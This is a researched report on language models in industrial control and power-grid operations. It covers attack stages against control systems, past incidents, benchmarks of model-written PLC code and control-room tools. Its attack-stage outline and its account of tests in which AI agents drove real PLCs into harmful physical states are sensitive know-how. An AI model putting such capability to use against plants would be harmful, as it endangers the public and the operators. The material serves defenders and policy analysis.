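# Language models in operational technology and the risks to critical infrastructure

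## Control systems and what an attack on one requires

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. Water treatment works, factories, pipelines, railways, power grids and even office lifts run on it. Information technology (IT) is an organisation's office computing, such as email, databases and business networks. The two used to have little in common, because OT consisted of specialised machines with their own protocols and no link to the outside. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how low-cost standard networking has since replaced much of that equipment. Plants have lost much of their isolation as a result.

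Language models are new to operational technology. They are AI systems trained on text, and they can answer questions, write code and, given tools, carry out tasks. Engineers use them to write programs for industrial machines, and grid operators and security teams have begun to use them too. Intruders have also used them, including in a break-in at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The worry is that an attack will have a physical consequence, which means a change in the real process, such as lost pressure, a blackout or damaged equipment, rather than just access to a computer. How much a model helps an attacker cause such a consequence depends on the obstacles the attacker would face without it.

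### From the water tank to the office

In a town's water system, for example, a pump station may lift water into a tank on a hill to provide pressure to the town below. A sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps and valves in a repeating cycle. Engineers program the PLC with a rule, such as to start the pump when the level drops below three metres and stop it when the level rises above five. The PLC applies the rule and sends a command to the pump motor, the water rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle starts again. This is called a control loop, and it can run for weeks without anyone intervening.

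Operators work one layer up, at a screen that shows the tank level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and lets them change the rule's limits or run the pump by hand. A utility with forty such stations cannot staff each one, so it uses SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which let operators monitor and control equipment at many sites. Radio, telephone lines, cable or satellite carry the readings to a control centre. The control centre usually also has a historian, which is a database of past readings, and an engineering workstation, which engineers use to load new programs into the PLCs.

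The office network sits beyond the control centre and handles billing, email and maintenance planning. None of this work requires access to the pump, but managers want the historian's figures for their energy budget, and the contractor who services the PLCs wants to log in from home, so the utility adds connections to the control system. The IT/OT boundary consists of these connections and the barriers the utility has put around them, such as firewalls, separate passwords and links that carry data only one way. The boundary is a real obstacle at a careful utility, but at a careless one most of the barriers shown on the network diagram are missing or ineffective.

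The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, number these layers using the Purdue model in their joint guidance on AI in OT. Sensors and motors are level 0, PLCs are level 1, operator screens and SCADA are level 2, site-wide systems such as the historian are level 3, and the business networks are levels 4 and 5. The agencies say language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant, while older kinds of predictive machine learning are used at the levels below. A language model can therefore have a lot of information about a plant without any connection to a PLC.

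A safety system sits outside this ladder. It is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit, whatever the ordinary controls do. At a pump station it may be just a switch, wired straight to the motor, that cuts the power when pressure gets too high. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites have full safety systems with their own sensors, logic and valves. Traditionally these were entirely separate from the ordinary controls, but some modern designs let the two communicate or even put both in one device. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) warns that putting both on one network greatly reduces the work an attacker has to do.

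### Why a plant is not an office

An office computer lasts three to five years, while NIST puts the usual life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A PLC that old may have no encryption, error logging or password, and too little memory to add them.

Patching is also difficult. Installing an update means stopping the equipment, and a plant plans such stops days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant must both test the update first, because even a slight change in how a control program behaves is a hazard. Sometimes there is no update because the vendor stopped supporting the old operating system long ago. A known flaw that an office would fix within days can therefore remain at a plant for a very long time.

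Control systems also have different security priorities from offices. Office security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. *Webs of Deception* (2025), an article for security professionals, restates the common view that control-system security puts industrial safety and the availability of the process first. NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety. For example, locking a screen after three wrong passwords is good practice in a payroll department, but it could get somebody hurt if it locked an operator out of a console during an emergency.

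Control systems are also fragile. Assante and Lee note that merely looking for devices on a control network can disrupt necessary communications or make communication hardware fail. Defenders therefore cannot freely run the inventory tools that office IT staff run every night. An intruder can also cause an outage by accident, without understanding the system. That possibility deserves more weight once software explores networks by trial and error.

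### The stages of a physical attack

Somebody who wants to do deliberate harm through the pump station, starting from outside, has five things to accomplish:

1. Enter the office network, typically by deceiving an employee or using a stolen password.
2. Cross the IT/OT boundary and reach the control network.
3. Understand the process: what each PLC does, what its numbers mean in metres and bars, and what the safety system will catch.
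4. Change the process, by altering a command, a limit or a program.
5. Produce a physical consequence, despite the safety system and despite operators who can see that something is wrong and take over by hand.

Other authors divide the sequence differently. Assante and Lee describe two stages. In the first, the attacker breaks in and gathers information. In the second, which can come long after the first, the attacker builds a capability for that one plant and tests it on similar or identical equipment before using it. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) adopts a five-step model that puts more weight on deception, ending with a "cleanup" in which the attacker makes operators believe a false account of the attack. It rates the access phase as the IT side's best chance to discover the intruder. Once the attacker reaches the control system, IT staff often do not know the process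 well enough to recognise what they are seeing.

These steps need not happen in order. If a utility has connected a PLC directly to the internet, an attacker can reach it without entering the office network or crossing the boundary to the control network. Attackers often begin learning how the system works from manuals, drawings and project files, which tend to be stored on the office network or with a supplier that keeps copies. An intruder who never gets past the office network may still obtain most of what a later attack would need.

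Press reports of "hacked" utilities often mistake an early stage of an attack for a late one. In *PLCBench*, a test of language models on real PLCs, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that even a command the PLC accepts may be unrelated to the process or too weak to keep it in a harmful state, or the PLC's own program may immediately undo it. An attacker has to get through every stage that applies, so the chance of completing the attack is smaller than the chance of passing any single stage.

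How hard each stage is also depends on the attacker's goal. Assante and Lee rank disrupting a control system as far easier than manipulating the process in a planned way, and being able to do so again later as harder still. An attacker needs little knowledge of water systems to shut down a pump station, but a lot to damage it in a predictable way.

### Four attacks before language models

For years, most specialists believed that serious physical attacks were rare because the third stage, understanding the process, was hard. They were thinking mainly of four incidents.

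Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, targeted the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The most detailed account, Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* (2013), distinguishes an IT layer, a control-system layer and a physical layer, and finds that the attack reflected "deep physical and functional knowledge" of the plant. Langner concedes that it remains unclear how much damage Stuxnet did.

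On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They attacked the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with company staff. A 2021 update to the alert attributes the attack to the Russian state. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) is a joint study by E-ISAC (the North American power industry's information-sharing centre) and SANS (a security training institute). It judges the attackers' long reconnaissance to have been a greater strength than their tools or expertise, and says they may have had six months or more inside the networks to carry it out.

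A second attack, on 17 December 2016, targeted a Ukrainian transmission substation. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* highlights how well the attackers understood the physical process. Yet the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes (Slowik, 2018).

Triton, the last of the four, was malware designed to destroy equipment at a Saudi oil refinery in 2017, according to a press report reproduced by Election Law Blog. It targeted the refinery's safety system, so its makers had to understand how the plant's protections worked as well as how the plant ran. Zhou and colleagues count Triton and Stuxnet among the attacks that prove tampering with control or protection functions can affect the physical process.

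The 2016 attack is perhaps the most instructive case, because its last phase failed even though the attackers knew how a grid works, had experience to draw on and had got into the control network. In a later reassessment, Dragos concluded that the blackout was only a first step, and that the attackers meant to disable protective equipment so that physical damage could follow. SecurityWeek reports that errors in the attackers' code caused the failure, and that the attack was less disruptive than the one a year earlier. The 2015 attack was not a catastrophe either. The outages lasted several hours, and E-ISAC and SANS rate their effect as low for the power system as a whole, though not for the companies concerned.

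Observers had described attacks on control systems both as easy and as impossible when Green, Krotofil and Abbasi published *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017). Using a small test plant, they worked through two examples to see what information an attacker would have to obtain, combine and understand before deliberately manipulating a process and staying hidden. They concluded that an attacker with few resources, relying on public tools alone, was unlikely to have the necessary knowledge.

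Langner disputed early on that such attacks require the resources of a state. He argued that Stuxnet's specific target obscured a general method, which a school could teach and which "can ultimately be implemented in algorithms".

The attackers in these four incidents had process knowledge, but that is weak evidence that an attack requires it. Four incidents is a small sample, and a patient, well-funded team will study its target whether or not it has to. Green and colleagues make a better argument, which starts from what the task demands. However, it covers only targeted manipulation that escapes notice, and does not rule out cruder attacks by people who know much less.

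### What a model could supply, and compared with what

To acquire and use process knowledge, an attacker has to get the plant's documents, understand them, and test the resulting plan against something that behaves like the plant. A language model helps most directly with understanding the documents. It can explain an engineering drawing to someone who has never seen one, translate a manual, or suggest what an abbreviation stands for. It cannot produce documents that the attacker does not have, and it cannot replace a test rig.

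At the other stages, models help in more familiar ways. To enter an office network, an attacker needs persuasive messages and some code, and models can write both. At the boundary, the intruder has to sort through many files and records from somebody else's network, a task models are good at. Changing the process also takes code, but in the less common languages and formats of industrial equipment. The contribution of models is least obvious at the last stage. An attacker can use a model to guess how pumps and pipes will respond, but the model cannot influence an operator who drives to the station and turns a handwheel.

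Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency that covers 226 works on AI and infrastructure security. They find that models help with reconnaissance, deceptive messages and parts of writing exploits (code or procedures that use a flaw in a system to do what its owner did not permit), but that the attacker still needs access, checking and judgement. They write that AI can reduce the effort of overcoming the barriers between IT and OT but does not remove them. Their literature search stopped in January 2026, which is a long time ago in this field.

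*Stinging the Swarm* (2026), a paper on defending plants, opens by claiming that a general-purpose model can work out an unfamiliar PLC with no manual or human help. The claim concerns a model run as an agent, which means it uses tools in a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. The paper uses this claim to motivate a defence, and the claim alone would be weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested agents by giving them network access to real PLCs that controlled simulated processes. In 75 of 240 runs, the agents caused the harmful physical condition and sustained it. They started already past the office network and the boundary, but success in nearly a third of runs is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only a team of specialists can get from a PLC to a physical effect.

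Whether this leaves attackers better off is a separate question of uplift, which is how much more a given person achieves with a model than with the best other means available to them. Thapa and colleagues are among those who use the term without specifying this baseline, though it matters a great deal. Suppose a capable amateur could make sense of a plant's documents in a month with textbooks and a search engine, and in a week with a model. The uplift is the three weeks saved, not the understanding itself. A retired control engineer with the same documents might save an afternoon. The next best means can also be another model, so a company that blocks a request achieves little if the attacker can get the same answer from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

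By this measure, the 75 runs show a capability but don't establish uplift, because nobody tested a person without a model on the same PLCs. Uplift also matters more at some stages than at others. An intruder who already has a stolen password gains almost nothing from better deceptive emails, but an intruder who has spent weeks looking at a control system without understanding any of the numbers may gain nearly everything from an explanation.

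## Language models that write programs for industrial controllers

Changing how a pump or a conveyor behaves usually means changing the program in its PLC. Engineers do this routinely, and since about 2023 researchers have been testing whether language models can do part of the work. The same skill would help someone write malicious scripts for controllers, but almost all careful measurement so far has been of legitimate programs, which can be compared with a correct answer.

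### Structured text and ladder logic

The international standard for PLC programming is IEC 61131-3. The 2013 edition, which most of the research uses, defines five languages, and engineers pick whichever suits the job and the people who will maintain the program.

Ladder logic is the language that maintenance staff tend to know. It looks like the wiring diagrams for the electrical relays that PLCs replaced. A program is a stack of horizontal rungs, each running from a power line on the left to a coil on the right, which represents an output such as a pump motor. Switch contacts along the rung represent conditions. If two contacts sit one after the other, both must close to switch on the coil, and if they sit on parallel branches, either one can switch it on. An electrician can follow the program at the panel without having studied programming.

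Structured text looks like an ordinary programming language such as Pascal, with IF statements, loops and assignments. According to *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), engineers use it for data processing and for complex control that the graphical languages cannot easily express. The other three languages are function block diagrams (ready-made blocks joined by lines), sequential function charts (steps, with the conditions for moving between them) and instruction list (a terse textual language close to machine code).

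Research on language models has mostly used structured text because it is the only one of the five languages that resembles conventional programming, as Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM4PLC*. Exceptions include *LLM4SFC* (2025), on generating sequential function charts, and *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), on proving properties of ladder diagrams. The success rates below are all for structured text, so they are a poor guide for a plant whose programs are mostly ladder logic.

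### Why Python is easier

Language models learned Python from an enormous amount of public code, but companies mostly keep their control programs private. Fakih and colleagues built their training and test data from OSCAT, an open-source library of control functions, and had 636 files left after discarding those that did not compile. Yang and colleagues report that models short of examples tend to use Pascal constructions that structured text does not have.

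Siemens, Rockwell and CODESYS (a programming platform for PLCs from many manufacturers) also each have their own dialect of structured text, with different syntax and built-in functions. Siemens adds hundreds of functions to the standard. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a plain request, 58% of its programs compiled for tasks from the OSCAT library in CODESYS, but only 15% for tasks from a Siemens function library. The Siemens functions were also longer, with a median of 69 lines against 20, so dialect probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

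Timing is a less obvious difficulty. A PLC runs its program repeatedly, in passes called scans, whereas a typical Python script runs once from top to bottom and stops. Some values carry over from one scan to the next, so putting two statements in the wrong order can briefly produce a wrong output.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a GPT-4o program that compiled but produced wrong outputs. They had asked for a shift register, a row of four bits that each pass their value to the next whenever a pulse arrives. The program has to start copying at the far end, or it overwrites the old values before moving them. GPT-4o's version started at the near end, so when all four bits were on and a zero arrived, the outputs became 0000 instead of 0111. The program ran to the end, where a reset happened to bring its outputs back in line with the correct ones, and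 only two scans in the middle were wrong. Production lines use shift registers to track which positions on a conveyor hold an item, and two wrong scans might well matter there.

The last difficulty is that a machine may not have carried out one command when the program issues the next. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a gripper that must take hold of a part before a lift raises it. The generated program closes the gripper, waits a fixed time and starts the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, even within its specified range, the lift goes up without the part. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip, but a reader who doesn't know how grippers behave would see nothing wrong with the code.

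### Generate, compile, verify, repair

Most research systems deal with these problems by surrounding the language model with tools that check its work. Fakih and colleagues built one of the first, and later systems have kept its general shape:

1. An engineer describes in ordinary language what the machine should do.
2. The language model drafts a design, including the states the machine can be in and the conditions for moving between them.
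3. The model writes structured text from the design.
4. A compiler either translates the program into a form that can run or reports errors. The pipeline sends the first error back to the model for repair. It sends only the first because one missing semicolon can cause several more errors further down.
5. The model turns the requirements into formal properties, which are statements exact enough for a machine to check. A model checker then searches for any way the program could break them. (The "model" in that name is a mathematical model of the program, not a language model.)
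6. If the checker finds a violation, the pipeline sends it back to the language model. The engineer can step in at any round, and loads the program once it has passed.

The team tried the result on a miniature factory with a real Siemens PLC, where it ran the automated warehouse.

The headline result is a rise in "generation success rate" from 47% to 72%. This rate is the share of 40 test programs that compiled, so it doesn't measure whether they did the right thing. Expert ratings are a better indication of that. A panel that did not know which system had written which program scored the correctness of GPT-4's programs at 2.25 out of 10 without the pipeline and 7.75 with it.

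Much of that may have depended on the engineer. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline without any human intervention and ran it on 23 tasks. Only 36% of its programs compiled, and fewer than 5% passed verification. The open-source compiler was part of the problem, because it sometimes rejected correct code, which the model then tried to fix. GPT-4o also had trouble writing valid formal properties, and Yang and colleagues concluded that this step still needed a person.

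Those 23 tasks come from *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which divided the work among agents that retrieved reference material, planned, coded, debugged and validated. All of its programs compiled, and 61% passed formal verification. *AutoPLC* reached 78% on the same tasks. Its main idea was to give the model worked examples and function descriptions for the vendor's dialect, and to use the vendor's own programming software as the compiler. On a larger set of 914 tasks, this raised the compile rate above 90%. When Yang and colleagues ran 71 of the compiled programs against test suites, 35 passed every test.

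The verification figures from this period are somewhat suspect because some of the properties being checked were wrong. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had PLC engineers audit the *Agents4PLC* tasks, which by then numbered 117. The engineers found defects in the marking scheme of 43 tasks, and the team eventually revised 53. Some properties contradicted each other, and others were tautologies, which every program satisfies, so proving one shows nothing about whether a program is correct.

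### A tank that must not overfill

A small example makes the difference between compiling, testing and proving easier to see. Take the town's pump station again, and suppose the requirement is that the pump must stop whenever the tank is above 90% full. A language model might write this:

```
IF auto_mode THEN
    IF level < 60 THEN pump := TRUE; END_IF;
    IF level > 90 THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;
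ELSE
    pump := start_button;
END_IF;
```

In automatic mode, the pump starts when the level drops below 60% and stops when it rises above 90%. Between those levels, the pump stays on or off as it was. In manual mode, the operator's start button controls the pump.

The program compiles, which shows that its statements are well formed and that it doesn't, for example, add a number to a word. The engineer then tests it in automatic mode, raising the level from 50% to 95% and letting it fall again. The pump starts, stops on the first scan above 90% and starts again below 60%, so every test passes. These tests show only that the program is right for the inputs the engineer tried, which did not include manual mode.

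To prove the program safe, the engineer states the requirement as a property, namely that the pump is always off when the level is above 90. In temporal logic this is written G(level > 90 → ¬pump), where G means "at every step". The model checker evaluates the property at the end of each scan, because that is when the PLC passes its outputs to the equipment. It lets the mode, the button and the level take any value, and looks for a sequence of scans that makes the property false. It reasons about large sets of cases at once instead of trying them one by one, so it can cover an input with thousands of possible values.

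For this program it finds a violation and returns the values that lead there, which are called a counterexample:

| Scan | Mode | Start button | Level | Pump after the scan | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic | Off | 50% | On | Holds |
| 2 | Automatic | Off | 91% | Off | Holds |
| 3 | Manual | On | 91% | On | Violated |

A checker that looks for the shortest counterexample would return the third row alone. Either way, the engineer (or the language model, if the pipeline passes the table back to it) can see that the manual branch has no interlock, which is a condition that blocks an action while it would be dangerous. One more line after the last END_IF repairs it:

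```
IF level > 90 THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

Structured text runs in order, so this assignment runs last, and the scan cannot end with the level above 90 and the pump on, whatever the two branches did. The checker now finds no counterexample and proves the property for every mode and every sequence of inputs. An engineer working in ladder logic might never have made the mistake, because it is natural there to put a "level not above 90" contact directly in front of the pump coil, where every route to the coil passes through it.

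The proof covers only the stated property. A program that never starts the pump would also satisfy it, so the engineer needs another property that specifies when the pump must run. The program also relies on a sensor for the tank level. If the sensor sticks at 70%, the program will overfill the tank despite the proof, so the plant still needs its safety system.

A subtler failure can occur when the language model writes both the program and the property. If the model reads the requirement as applying only to automatic mode, it will omit the interlock from the manual branch and manual mode from the property, so the checker will find nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues found a real case in a program that the *Agents4PLC* pipeline had generated to hand a part to a receiver. The program waited for confirmation of receipt before releasing the part, as the properties required, but the receiver could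 confirm receipt only after the release. The program would have waited forever, yet it passed all the checks that the pipeline had written for it.

Programs that use timers are also hard to verify. For example, the requirement might be to stop the pump only after the level has stayed above 90% for five seconds, which is a common way to ignore splashes. Tu and colleagues looked at 32 generated programs with timers of this kind, and their verification tools could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties. Other tools may do better, but this is a large gap because timers are so common in control programs.

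### What models managed in 2026

Three benchmarks from 2026 included GPT-5.5, each with a different kind of task. Chen and colleagues used 301 short programs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Tu and colleagues put the model in a pipeline with checks and repair, first on the 117 corrected tasks and then on 65 sections of larger projects. Kim and colleagues connected each generated program to a simulated machine and checked whether the machine finished its job.

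| Benchmark | Measure | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Program compiles | 97% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs match the reference on every scan | 84% |
| Tu and colleagues, separate programs | At least 80% of properties proved | 82% |
| Tu and colleagues, project sections | Average agreement with reference outputs | 65 out of 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, easy tasks | Simulated machine completes the task | 84% |
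| Kim and colleagues, hard tasks | Simulated machine completes the task | 25% |

In the third row, a program counts as verified if the checker can prove four-fifths of its properties. If the tank program had come with five properties, it could have failed the one about overfilling and still counted as verified, as long as it satisfied the other four.

Language models get longer programs right much less often than short ones. Across the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested with a plain request, 87% of programs were right when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, and 49% when it had more than 80. They sorted 157 wrong programs by cause. The largest group, 27%, updated an output wrongly. Another 22% had faults in arithmetic or at boundaries (such as "above 90" where the requirement meant "90 or above"), and 16% had faults in timing or in the order of calls. Many of the errors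 lasted only briefly, so a test that checked only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 wrong programs.

This also explains why repairing compiler errors can raise the compile rate without producing more correct programs. In the same benchmark, an adapted version of the *LLM4PLC* pipeline raised the compile rate from 85% to 91%, but 74% of programs were correct with the pipeline and 75% without it. Choosing among programs by running them worked better. Chen and colleagues had each model write some tests before it wrote any code, then generate five programs, and they kept the program that did best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs to 83%, even though the tests came from the same model and could be wrong.

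Tu and colleagues saw a similar benefit from running the code. One task, from an oil refinery, required a setting of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter was faulty. An early version of the program compiled but used a single setting for both. When the pipeline simulated low flow and read back 2,500, it could send the model a specific error to fix. Adding this kind of check in a trial with one of the smaller models raised the agreement score from 44 to 54, while the share of programs that compiled barely changed.

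The three teams disagree about how much a full verification pipeline helps. Tu and colleagues report that *SemaPLC* beat its competitors with all seven models they tried. Kim and colleagues adapted four pipelines, including *SemaPLC*, and found no consistent gain over asking GPT-5.5 directly for the program. Chen and colleagues rebuilt *SemaPLC* with the older GPT-4o, and it solved 46% of tasks, while GPT-4o alone solved 73%. Neither side's results are decisive, because Tu and colleagues were testing their own system and the other two teams used adaptations with limited budgets. The rebuilt version marked only 75 of the 301 programs as finished, but 69 of those were correct. A checker this strict rejects too many programs to be a good way of producing code, but it might help engineers decide which programs to look at first.

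The drop to 25% on hard tasks is the most important result in the table for real plants. Kim and colleagues call a task hard when several independent jobs have to share equipment, such as two production orders that need the same shuttle. The machine also broke a safety rule, for example by moving when an interlock should have held it, in 65% of the runs on hard motion tasks with GPT-5.5 and 32% on hard material-handling tasks. The simulated machines have not been compared with physical ones, so the exact rates may not carry over.

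The completion rate on the hard tasks probably won't stay at 25% for long. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed about a tenth of the easy tasks in the same benchmark, and GPT-5.5 completed most of them. OpenAI has already released stronger models than GPT-5.5, but someone would have to run the test again to measure any improvement.

### Assistants in the engineering office

Vendors already offer AI tools for programming controllers. Siemens sells an Engineering Copilot for TIA Portal, the software in which engineers program its PLCs, and CODESYS has its own AI-supported engineering tools. Rockwell and Schneider have introduced assistants as well. Siemens also funded *LLM4PLC*, and Siemens employees co-wrote both that paper and *AutoPLC*.

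The best-described assistant in industrial use is *SemaPLC*, which staff at the industrial robot maker KUKA developed with colleagues from the appliance company Midea. It works inside KUKA's engineering software. It looks up the names and interfaces the project already uses, edits only the relevant part, compiles the project and runs a test copy with simulated inputs. It has two repair attempts for each check. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, so only tests of the current version count towards verification. If it runs out of attempts, it reports the job as incomplete and lists the open checks for an engineer.

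Even after a program passes those checks, Tu and colleagues leave the decision to use it in a plant to plant-specific tests and to commissioning under an engineer's control. Kim and colleagues call for independent engineering review before anyone uses generated code on physical equipment, which fits the official advice on human oversight. The assistant does not need a connection to a running PLC for any of this work. KUKA also runs open-weight models on its own computers, so that source code and control requirements never leave the company. That seems sensible, because an attacker could learn a lot from those files.

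The KUKA team reports that PLC development time fell by an average of 45% across several internal projects, where a typical job used to take about one person-month. This vendor figure rests on reports from the projects, and the team doesn't explain how it measured the time or what baseline it used. The team also describes an engineer who expected to work overtime before a holiday but finished the code in a day. He had not yet tried the code on site when he told the story.

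Fakih and colleagues report a larger difference, 12 hours by hand against two to six minutes with a model. The 12 hours is the average time members of their own team took to program one part of the miniature factory. The two to six minutes includes only the model's running time, not the engineer's review or the 32 hours it took to set up the fine-tuned version.

Yang and colleagues sought opinions from people with less of a stake in the result. They recruited five experts who did not know them, including three working automation engineers, to judge a sample of generated programs. One engineer with seven years' experience and strict standards found that seven of the ten programs he reviewed met the requirements. The experts rated even programs that failed to compile above four out of five as a starting point for their own work. Their main safety complaints were missing checks on input values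 and poor error handling. One objection was similar to the tank example. In manual mode, a program used the position of a button to judge whether a motor was running forwards or in reverse, although the relay behind the button takes time to act.

An engineer has to find faults like that by reading and testing the code, and whether an assistant saves any time depends largely on how long this takes. Neither the KUKA team nor Fakih and colleagues report that time. The check is probably quick for a 20-line function that is right nearly nine times in ten, but for a longer program that is wrong about half the time, it could take up much of the time the model saved.

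## Language models in electricity grid operations

Electricity grid operators have begun to use language models, mostly for reading and paperwork, and researchers are testing models on the calculations that keep a grid secure. Operators often have less time for checks than an engineer testing a new PLC program, because power stations have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it.

### What a control room does

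Operators in a grid control room have to keep electricity supply and demand equal. When customers draw more power than the power stations produce, the generators slow slightly and the frequency of the current drops below normal (60 hertz in North America). Automatic controls correct small differences within seconds. Operators work over longer periods, forecasting demand, scheduling power stations for the next day and telling some of them to raise or lower their output.

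Operators also have to keep every line within its limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it. Operators usually can't choose which line power flows through, because it divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. The normal way to relieve a heavily loaded line is therefore to change which power stations run.

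A grid must keep its current flows within limits. Because equipment fails without warning, it must also be able to lose any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N-1 rule because a network of N elements has to work with N-1 of them.

### The single-failure rule with three lines

Suppose three identical lines connect a group of power stations to a city. Each is rated at 100 megawatts (MW), and together they carry 210 MW.

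| Condition | Line A | Line B | Line C | All within 100 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 70 | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Line A fails | 0 | 105 | 105 | No |
| Line B fails | 105 | 0 | 105 | No |
| Line C fails | 105 | 105 | 0 | No |

Nothing is overloaded at present, but the grid is insecure. If line A failed and protective equipment then disconnected line B, line C would have to carry all 210 MW, more than twice its rating, and the city would probably lose its supply. Two lines can carry 200 MW between them, so 200 MW is the secure limit for all three. The operator has to move 10 MW of generation to the city's side of the lines before anything has gone wrong. (Many grids allow a line to exceed its normal rating briefly in an emergency, which the example ignores.)

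Maintenance lowers the limit. If the owner takes line A out of service for repairs, the grid must be able to withstand the loss of either remaining line, so the secure limit falls to 100 MW and the city needs 110 MW from somewhere else. Two maintenance requests that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the owners of lines A and B both choose Tuesday, the city depends on line C alone. Grid operators therefore examine planned outages in advance.

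Adding up ratings gives the wrong answer when lines differ, and real lines are rarely identical. In a common approximation, each parallel line takes a share of the flow proportional to 1/x, where x is its reactance (its opposition to alternating current). Suppose line C has half the reactance of lines A and B. With all three in service, C carries half the flow, and A and B carry a quarter each. If A fails, C takes two-thirds and reaches its 100 MW rating when the total is only 150 MW. The secure limit is therefore 150 MW, even though any two of the lines have combined ratings of 200 MW. A real grid has thousands of lines in loops, so engineers calculate its limits with software.

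### Advice, studies and commands

Language models can do grid work that affects equipment more or less directly. The least direct use is advice, such as finding the right page of a procedure, summarising tomorrow's outages or drafting a report. A more direct use is running a study, where the model sets up a calculation and operators may use the result as a limit. The most direct use is issuing a command, for example to open a circuit breaker or change a generator's output.

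An error in advice does no harm if somebody notices it. A faulty study is worse because it can produce a wrong operating limit that the whole control room then follows. A wrong command changes the grid immediately. The tools described below give advice or run studies, and a person decides what to do. But if an operator habitually approves every action a tool recommends, the tool is in effect issuing commands.

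### California's outage tool

The main deployment is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages the power system for about 80% of the state and a small part of Nevada. In July 2025, CAISO announced a pilot of Genie, a tool from the Minnesota software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). GovTech's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California’s Electric Grid* reports that OATI wanted to speed up the daily review of planned outages of transmission lines and generators, most of which never interrupt anyone's electricity. At about six every evening, grid managers go through the next day's outages, scanning the text for keywords and calculating how the loss of a line or transformer might affect supply.

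Genie reads the outage requests and the free-form notes attached to them, using CAISO's dictionary of operational terms. OATI also gave it data on past outages and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The pilot had four agents, which CAISO's operators tested one at a time because OATI worried about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). One kind of agent picks out keywords and flags discrepancies, another looks for similar past outages, and another writes nightly summaries.

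OATI aimed to have Genie available in CAISO's outage software by December 2025. At the end of that year, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, by CAISO chief executive Mainzer (2025), still described Genie as a pilot for coordinating planned maintenance requests. In February 2026, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), which announced an industry conference session, said the session would cover deployment but also described Genie as still in development with CAISO.

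Genie has since gone into production, Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a report on a panel at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, so this is the vendor's account, although it draws on a presentation by CAISO's adviser Gopakumar Gopinathan. The production version writes nightly reports, answers questions about procedures with citations, monitors critical outages, and alerts staff when conditions change. Some of its agents start work automatically when an event occurs. Reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

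CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages each day. Analysts spend a combined total of about 40 hours reviewing each day's requests, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night.

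Genie's eight minutes of computer time do not replace all 40 hours of staff time, because people still review the results in the morning. In 2025 CAISO was working out how long its staff took to review outages, so that it could measure any saving. Khuhro does not report how many of the 40 hours remain, or how often Genie misses a problem that a reviewer would have caught. When someone at the panel asked how to test for missed events, the panellists recommended comparing the tool's output with classical methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence.

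### Tools for other control rooms

Other organisations described similar tools in 2026, mostly at an earlier stage. Control rooms receive large numbers of alarms, and in March the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) demonstrated aLLarMa, an assistant that lets operators ask in plain English which alarms concern voltage, or which are "chattering" (switching on and off repeatedly). EPRI has recently added basic suggested actions. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents another alarm assistant, from a US national laboratory, that runs a model on local computers.

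EPRI has also built Raphson, an assistant for engineers who study the grid. An engineer states an objective, and Raphson drafts a scope of work for approval. Its agents then set up batches of simulations, fix simple errors in the grid model and write a report. EPRI is testing it on protection studies, which check whether the equipment that disconnects faulty lines will act when it should.

New York may soon provide a better picture of how utilities use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the lists will include many systems other than language models. Most of the uses already made public are outside the control room, such as customer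 service at Consolidated Edison and the analysis of drone data on vegetation at the New York Power Authority.

### Leaving the calculation to a solver

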